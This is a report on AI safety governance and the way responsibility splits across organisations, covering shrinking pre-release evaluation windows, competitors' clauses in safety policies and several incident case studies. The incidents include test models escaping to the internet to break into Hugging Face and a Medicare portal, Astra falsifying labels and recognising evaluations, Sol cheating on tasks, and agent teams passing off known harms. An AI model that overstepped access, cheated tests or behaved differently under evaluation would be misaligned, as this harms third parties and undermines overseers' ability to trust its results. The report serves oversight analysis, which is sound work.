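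A written agreement would probably have helped with the wheel flanges, because somebody would have had to ask who would grease them. It would do less for the Dublin tenant. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of high-risk uses, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets credit. A chatbot that books repairs probably isn't a high-risk use, so nobody would have to make the agreement, keep the logs or report the fault. The product company would mainly have to make sure tenants know they are talking to a machine.

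Even for a high-risk system, the parties can write down only the hazards they have thought of. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make hazards harder to foresee. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* points out that an agent may search for another company's service and start using it in the middle of a task. This creates an interface while the product is running, too late for anyone to have tested it or signed an agreement about it. The railway did not have this problem, because trains could not choose their own track.

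### How a weak rule can lower safety

Assigning a duty to one company can also give another company a reason to do less. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, demonstrate this with a game between a general-purpose developer and a specialist who adapts the model for one use. It runs in this order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, for the specialist or for both.
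2. The two companies agree to split the revenue. The developer will get a share *δ* and the specialist the rest.
3. The developer builds the model and brings it to safety level *β*₀.
4. The specialist raises the level to *β*₁, or leaves it where it is.

If either walks away, both get nothing. Buyers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is *r* × *β*₁, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. The payoffs are:

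Developer: *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²

Specialist: (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

Let *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1, and let the companies split the revenue equally. With no regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to the product's safety, because any more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer adds 0.25 for the same reason. The product's safety ends up at 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.

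Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49 and requires nothing of the developer. This lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49, because the developer knows that the specialist must deliver 0.49 however safe the product already is. By contributing nothing, the developer saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.005 in revenue. The specialist has to do all the work, and still makes just enough profit to stay in business.

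The next table applies the same formulas to other rules, still with an equal split:

| Minimum safety level | Developer contributes | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist only | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
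| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, a rule for the specialist alone lowers safety if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.50. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by doing nothing, so it carries on as before. Above 0.50, the rule requires more safety than the companies would have delivered anyway, so safety rises. Laufer and colleagues prove that some harmful range exists however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. In their version of the 0.49 case, the companies bargain first and the developer takes about 88% of the revenue, but safety still ends at 0.49.

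A strict rule for the specialist alone can work, but it leaves the specialist with no profit. With minimum levels for both, the product is just as safe and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. A promise could not have achieved this, because once the developer had done its share, the specialist would earn most by going back to adding 0.25, and the developer knows it. Regulation makes the promise binding, which might explain why some companies ask for it.

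The game is purely theoretical, and its assumptions overstate what the specialist can do. It treats safety as a single quantity, so the specialist can make up for anything the developer skips. A real product company can put a filter in front of an AI model but usually can't remove a dangerous ability from it, so a developer that cut its safety work could do far more damage than the drop from 0.50 to 0.49 suggests. The specialist in the game can also see exactly how safe the AI model is, whereas the software company in the Dublin case has to rely on what the developer publishes.

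The EU has so far avoided the arrangement that backfires, because it regulated AI developers before regulating the companies that build on their models. But much of what it requires from most developers is documentation, not a minimum level of safety. A government that regulated only the uses of AI, and only weakly, would be closer to that arrangement.

### Who can switch the product off

Several parties could stop the chatbot in Dublin. The housing association can take it off its website, and the product company can withdraw it from every landlord that uses it. The cloud platform or the developer can cut off the product company. The EU's AI Office also regulates the most powerful general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, order changes and impose fines, according to *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*, a newsletter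 from the legal-technology company HaystackID.

The deployer of a high-risk system will have a duty to stop using it in some cases, as well as the ability. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, a law firm's copy of the text, sets out the rule that a deployer with reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk must tell the supplier and the authorities, and suspend its use. Unlike Railtrack, the deployer faces no delay payment for stopping, although it may have let go the staff who used to answer the phone. The weak point is that the duty depends on having "reason to think" there may be a risk. The housing association's log shows that the rule about double bookings was satisfied, so the association has no reason to suspect anything until a tenant complains or is hurt.

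Once someone finds the fault, AI is much easier to correct than the railway was. Replacing the rail at Welham Green needed steel, machines and a closed line, and every other cracked rail needed its own repair. The product company can rewrite its instruction about double bookings in a few minutes and send the correction to every landlord at once. A developer can do the same on a larger scale. OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and began withdrawing it within days.

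A developer's fix to a hosted model reaches every user only if they all use the corrected version. Many business customers keep using one version so that their product doesn't change unexpectedly, and they get the correction when they choose to switch. Anyone who has downloaded an open model may never get the correction, because the developer can't recall the copy.

Customers have good reason to be cautious about updates. *AI Supply Chains* warns that a change to a model can break products built on it, and that the company downstream may be unable to reverse the effect without changing supplier. In Cen and colleagues' map, 852 organisations are within two steps of OpenAI along reported supply ties, and 924 are within two steps of Anthropic. A developer that fixes one customer's problem could therefore cause problems for others it has never heard of, whereas Railtrack knew which trains ran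 over its track.

### Teams inside one firm

Work within a single developer is also fragmented. Separate teams gather data, train the model, test its safety and turn it into a product, each with its own goals. This should be easier to manage than a chain of companies. *AI Supply Chains* argues that teams in one organisation can resolve problems without the communication barriers that exist between firms. They don't need to amend a contract or protect trade secrets from each other, and a chief executive can settle their arguments.

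The railway's experience suggests that keeping work within one organisation helps only if its people share what they know. British Rail ordered trains without using what its own laboratory had learned about rail fatigue, and the points at Grayrigg failed even though Network Rail employed its own maintenance staff. An AI developer whose safety testers and product managers rarely speak to each other could have similar trouble, and outsiders would find it harder to notice because there would be no contract or audit to examine.

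Keeping safety work in-house also makes it less independent. A company's testers may understand a model better than anyone else, but they ultimately report to an executive who wants to release it. An external evaluator such as the UK AI Security Institute does not depend on that executive for pay or promotion. It may also try attacks that the developer's staff have not thought of, which makes it more useful than a second team with the same training and blind spots. External evaluators can therefore improve oversight if they have enough expertise and access, but access usually depends on the developer's agreement.

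But an evaluator that receives only the model knows no more about the Dublin diary than the developer does. The double-booking rule is in the product company's instructions, and the boiler appointment is in the housing association's records. If one firm had done all three jobs, its testers might still not have thought of trying a gas smell on a tenant with a booking, but they could at least have run the test without asking another company for anything.

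## Has competition shortened AI safety checks?

Developers usually decide how long external evaluators get to test a model before its release. Evaluators reportedly had six months to test GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. They had three to eight days to test several recent models. The drop is fairly well documented, but it is harder to show that competition caused it.

### How long evaluators get

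Developers publish a safety report, called a system card, with most major models, and some evaluators publish their own reports. In the table below, the three days for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the four weeks for GPT-5 come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The other durations come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's collection of material from system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so the collection's quotations from the originals are more reliable than its summaries. The collection gives no quotation for the three working days in the Opus 4.6 row.

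| Model and release | External evaluator | Time | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Individual experts | About 7 months | Start of recruiting to launch |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its faults | About 2.5 months | First access to launch |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | First access to end of testing |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access |
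| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | Testing |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks, of which 3 for testing | First access to launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days | First access to launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Testing |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Testing |
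| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute; its American counterpart, CAISI | 3 working days; 1 week | Unclear |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | Testing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not disclosed | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | Testing |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. Seven months before GPT-4's launch, OpenAI began recruiting experts to try out the model and give feedback, but it did not state how long any of them had access. METR instead runs a fixed set of long software tasks. An evaluator with a week's access may also spend part of it getting the tests to work. Many system cards give no duration, so the models in the table may not be typical.

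The biggest drop in testing time came in 2024, between GPT-4o in May and o1-preview in September, although even that compares a group of red-teamers with a single organisation. Testing time has not declined steadily since. METR had six days to test OpenAI's o1-preview, three weeks for GPT-5 and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK AI Security Institute's time on Anthropic's models fell from eight days to three working days in under three months.

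The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before its release. No later model in the table has a documented period that long. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that external evaluators often get limited time, access and information, which can make their results less rigorous.

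According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute for testing before release, although it gave similar American organisations access. Three months earlier the US government had temporarily barred foreign users from two other Anthropic models, so politics may explain this refusal better than a hurry to launch.

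### What evaluators can do in a few days

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and had even less time to test it. It decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it wanted "would have taken a significant amount of time". Anthropic reported this in the system card and released the model on 5 February, on or close to schedule.

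Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's written reasoning on two of them. That was enough time to run many tests. In one, Astra had to label data for a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, and it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the instructions explained what harm false data would do, it falsified none in 20,000 runs, so we can be 95% confident that the true rate with those instructions is below about 1 in 6,700.

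But Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. A model that recognises a test may behave differently with customers, and repeating the same test can't show whether it does. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, given its high awareness of being evaluated and the short time available.

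With more time, Apollo might have built tests that Astra was less likely to recognise, but other problems need more than time. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long people take to do the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completes in half of its attempts. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR also wants to know whether models are learning to evade their developers' monitoring, but it says no ordinary pre-release test can establish this, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

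An evaluator can also run out of time to check a fix. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own programme of outside testing had confirmed the fix. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK institute could not run the tests it needed to verify the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

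### What testers and staff report

The best-known account of shorter safety tests is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* took the quoted word in its headline from a current tester. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, and that it used automated tools and tested nearly final models. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework.

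The system cards partly support the Financial Times report. METR had only six days with o1-preview and seven with GPT-4.5, but it had at least 15 with o3, which OpenAI released in the same month as the report. The comparison with GPT-4 also exaggerates the cut in testing time if many of GPT-4's testers used the model only occasionally over those six months.

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers now had days to study a model, down from weeks. The article doesn't name these testers or give their number, and it includes no reply from the developers on this point. It also describes problems that have little to do with launch dates. Testers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on usage. A harder hacking test might need unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

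Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing windows are short because testing is voluntary and evaluators have to stay on the companies' good side. This explanation differs from competition because an evaluator with a legal right to four weeks would get four weeks however close the race between companies was.

David Robinson made a more specific complaint under his own name. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped write its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. After resigning, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks is needed, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026), a Reuters story. This is one person's account, but few people have seen as many launches from the inside. OpenAI replied that it pauses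 training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

The warnings of November 2026 concerned models that OpenAI and Anthropic had not released, so they are evidence of pressure to come, not of tests already cut short. In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

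By far the largest group of insiders, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. This is good evidence that staff feel the pressure, but the statement does not mention the length of safety tests.

None of these accounts identifies a test that a company shortened because a rival was about to launch. Lord Cullen had similar difficulty linking Railtrack's punctuality targets to specific safety decisions.

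### Promises that depend on competitors

The companies have been more open about competition in their written policies. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

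Anthropic dropped that promise in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February. The policy separates what the company plans to do itself from a more ambitious list of protections for the whole industry, and says of that list, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic withdrew the promise before facing this situation, which it acknowledges "has not yet arisen".

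In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and cared more about competitiveness. Some of the protections it had once planned, such as security against the most capable state hackers, may be beyond any single company. Its tests were also inconclusive. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't show that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that it is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished, so the pace of AI development weakened this safety check even though no one cut it short.

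According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

An appendix to the policy sets out when Anthropic will still delay for safety. It applies mainly to "highly capable" models, defined for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
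| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead" |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but "not necessarily delay" |
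| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's own list omits the situation in the last row, where speed pressure is greatest. As in the race model, only a comfortable lead allows for caution. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and still kept an appendix on competitors.

The new version also added some checks. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In some cases it must also show a fuller report to outside reviewers, who get 30 days to comment, far longer than most evaluators get with a model.

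OpenAI had written a similar exception into its policy ten months earlier. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

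Critics singled out this clause, according to Fortune (2025). Its conditions make it narrower than it sounds, and a public announcement would at least let outsiders object. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met those conditions. In 2026 OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

These policies are the best evidence that competition affects safety decisions, because the companies wrote them and gave competition as a reason. But they concern what a company may do in future, and neither clause proves that OpenAI or Anthropic has yet removed a safeguard or shortened a test because of a rival.

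### When companies have slowed down

Companies under competitive pressure have sometimes chosen to wait. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a delay in training the company's next model. Anthropic had put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

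The forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the measure will do little to delay dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that their model's median estimate is a delay of two to three days, which they consider slightly too low. Research at Anthropic continues in the meantime, and pretraining is only one source of progress. The forecasters want an immediate pause in AI research, so they have a reason to find smaller measures inadequate.

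Anthropic can still use the six weeks to protect this particular model from theft, even if they delay dangerous capabilities only briefly. But the estimate affects how strongly the six-week delay suggests that the company will put safety ahead of its position in the race. The evidence is weak if the delay barely slows Anthropic's progress, and much stronger if Amodei is right about how much progress the company loses.

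Anthropic also agreed to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more. He predicts that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model too, so their result is not independent support. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly small.

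There are earlier cases as well:

- **April 2026:** Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had grown so much. It gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive work on computer security.
- **June 2026:** OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. The Information linked such staged releases to the Trump administration's recent confrontation with Anthropic, so this may show the government's influence more than the company's restraint.
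- **Summer 2026:** After its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI tightened its internal controls. As it prepared GPT-6 Astra, it paused internal work that did not meet the new safeguards until it did. It also began to require alignment tests before staff could use such models.

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times it has had no real choice.

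These cases show that competition does not always prevent a company from stopping, but they are weaker evidence about testing. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026, yet five months later the UK institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

### Other reasons for shorter tests

OpenAI's main explanation is automation. Its 2025 framework describes a growing set of automated evaluations that can keep pace with more frequent releases, alongside slower studies led by experts. Apollo's tens of thousands of runs in three days partly support this. A computer can repeat a known test quickly, but people still have to notice odd results, think of new experiments and interpret the results. Apollo lacked time for that work on Opus 4.6.

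Releases have also become more frequent, and OpenAI says it can now improve a model without a major new training run. An evaluator who has tested one version needs less time to test a slightly better one. The time spent on each model also understates the total time spent testing. METR's figures for four OpenAI releases in 2025 (GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) add up to eight or nine weeks. Testing too often can make tests worse. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

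Apollo had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra, even though the model was not a minor update. OpenAI called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed and the first to reach its "Critical" level for hacking ability. OpenAI also used other outside testers, including the UK institute, so the external testing was not limited to Apollo's three days.

Some testing now happens after launch. Red-teamers went on attacking GPT-4o until late June 2024, about six weeks after its launch, and OpenAI now monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers let it use tools. Robinson objects to relying on this because the company strengthens its safeguards only after a problem has appeared. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, wants testing to happen earlier. He argues that a capable, misaligned model could do harm before release, during training or internal tests. If he is right, the number of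 days spent testing before launch is becoming a poorer measure of safety oversight, and a company could lengthen that period without checking the most dangerous stage.

The table leaves out some forms of external review. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked outside experts to examine its methods and results over several weeks rather than repeat its expensive experiments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this review and the terms for access, payment and publication, but sets no minimum time for a test.

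Of these explanations, automation depends least on competition, since a developer with no rivals would also want faster tests. Frequent releases depend on it more, because companies release often partly to keep up with one another. Competition could therefore shorten each model's tests even if no manager told testers to hurry. To measure this effect, researchers would need the start and end dates of every external test, so they could check whether tests were shorter just before or after a rival launched a model. Developers publish too few of these dates for that comparison.

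## Do AI failures arise between organisations?

A few AI failures are much better documented than the tests. After the railway crashes, investigators asked who had known of the hazard, who was responsible for it, who checked the work, whom the checkers told, and whether one integrated railway would have prevented the crash. The same questions apply to four AI cases: a fatal road crash in 2018, two break-ins by OpenAI's models in 2026, and a theft from a cryptocurrency exchange the same year. Only the road crash has had a full official investigation with public findings.

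### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reported on the crash in November 2019.

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a crossing. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the inattention of the test driver, who had been looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and driver supervision. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Managers could review video from inside the cars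 but rarely did, and the test division had no dedicated safety manager.

The Information later reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in the company's test programme, had emailed executives five days before the crash to warn that the cars were routinely in accidents.

Two other organisations had some part in the crash. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving because the two systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 runs. The problem looks like that of the wheel and the rail, except that one company, Uber, knew about the conflict and decided how to deal with it. After the crash, Uber found a way to run both systems at once.

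The other organisation was Arizona's transport department, which the NTSB criticised for insufficient oversight of the tests. A stricter regulator could have asked for a safety plan before allowing the cars on the road. But Uber wrote the software, employed the driver and set the rules for monitoring her. A single company that made both the car and the software could easily have had the same distracted driver.

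### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards off so that the results would show the models' full ability. OpenAI had meant to keep the models off the internet, but they gained access to it and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test.

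OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report allow a fairly detailed account of who had the evidence and when.

| Date | Who had evidence | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team | Saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call responders | Traced suspicious activity to the test and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
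| 5–7 July | OpenAI's incident leaders | Took a compromised internal system offline and blocked known weaknesses, after which testing resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Announced that it had suffered a break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 20 July | Both companies | Compared their evidence and found that OpenAI's models were probably responsible |

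The leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen signs of it in May. This is much like what happened to the ultrasonic results at Hatfield, except that no contract or company boundary separated the people involved, since OpenAI built the models, ran the test and owned the network.

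OpenAI also had a monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used the monitor on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on this test. The company estimates that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is for the current monitor, and OpenAI has since used the incident to improve its monitoring, so the July version might have done worse.

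After the incident, OpenAI began to write clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The decision to clarify who can stop a test suggests that staff were unsure of this in June.

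The boundary between the two companies mattered later, when each had half of the evidence. OpenAI held files containing stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies were in contact on 17 July but did not link the evidence for another three days. By the time OpenAI realised what had happened, Hugging Face had gone to the FBI, according to The Decoder.

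That delay can't have caused the break-in, which had ended on 13 July. But the agents went on attacking OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster. If the companies had compared evidence on 17 July, OpenAI could have stopped the tests two days before that.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret" (Fortune, 2026). His company's business depends on developers sharing their work, so we would expect him to favour openness. But he has a point in this case, because no outsider could have acted on the warnings of May and June.

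### Three months to tell Australia

The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to review its earlier tests, and the company found that one of its models had broken into an Australian government website in June. The website, run by the government agency Services Australia, was a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an experimental model, without the full safeguards of its public products, to research spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it gained unauthorised access to the portal. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

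Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament. In Australian time, the delay breaks down as follows:

| Period | Days | Who knew of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI and, from 11 September, a growing number of Australian officials |

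OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, so OpenAI may have known about it for more than 29 days. Most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed what its own model had done. Telling Services Australia on the day of discovery would have shortened the delay by about a third.

When OpenAI did report the breach, it emailed an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours later. They spent the next working days confirming the weakness was real. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

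The email was also incomplete. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the later statement reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that read only the email would not know it had an urgent reason to change its passwords.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better. According to Bot Mutiny's account, OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and then send the agencies a detailed report, but now thinks it should have shared early findings sooner.

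Integration is not a realistic remedy here, since nobody would merge OpenAI with an Australian benefits agency. The railway companies had contracts with each other and knew whose trains ran on whose track. Services Australia had not hired OpenAI for this work or agreed to take part in its tests, so the two had no arrangement for reporting a fault. They needed a deadline for reporting faults and a monitored contact address.

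The break-in itself was different, because either organisation could have prevented it alone. OpenAI could have restricted the model's internet access, as it has since begun to do, and Services Australia could have found the weakness in its portal.

### The Binance theft

The hackers who stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2026 hijacked an AI tool that belonged to Binance. The company was therefore responsible for both the tool and the money, so there was no obvious boundary between organisations where the danger could be missed. This would be a counterexample to the idea that AI failures come from divided responsibility.

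It is only a possible one, because a company can own a tool and still rely on someone else's model inside it, or on a supplier's advice about what the tool can safely do. The theft may also have been an ordinary security failure that happened to involve AI.

### What happens when AI agents share a job

Researchers cannot rerun any of these cases with the work organised differently, but they can reorganise a team of AI agents and run it again. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligning AI Teams* to find out why models that behave well alone can behave worse together.

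In the main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had two goals: to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. In the final test, 28 of the 100 patients had sepsis, and the agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose which to give up. Catching 27 of the cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, while staying within budget would mean treating at most 14 people and leaving at least half the sepsis cases untreated.

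Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager split the work into eight parts, and the programmers could not message each other. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, agents built a news recommender and had to weigh misinformation against page views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. Across the two tasks, using a more capable model did not reliably make teams either safer or less safe.

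To look for diffusion of responsibility, the researchers used another model to check the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did each of these less often, and more often ignored a problem, explained it away or left it to someone else.

The next table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, averaged over the five models, and how much of that advantage remains after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing.

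| Arrangement | Advantage over the ordinary team | Advantage left | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 14 points | 6% |
| Team with a lead and a specification | 32 points | 12 points | 62% |

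So differences in checking and fixing account for 84% of the gap between one agent and a team. Allowing for testing alone reduces the 24-point gap to 18, and adding whether anyone noticed the harm reduces it to 17. It falls to 4 only when the analysis also includes whether anyone tried to fix the problem. In these teams, as on the Welham Green curve before the Hatfield crash, knowing about a fault helped little unless someone acted on it.

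The 84% figure needs some caution because the researchers assigned agents to teams but did not assign the behaviours, so something else could have affected both the fixing and the score. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have made it more likely to report evasion in runs that ended badly, although it had to support each judgement with a quotation. For the recommender, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

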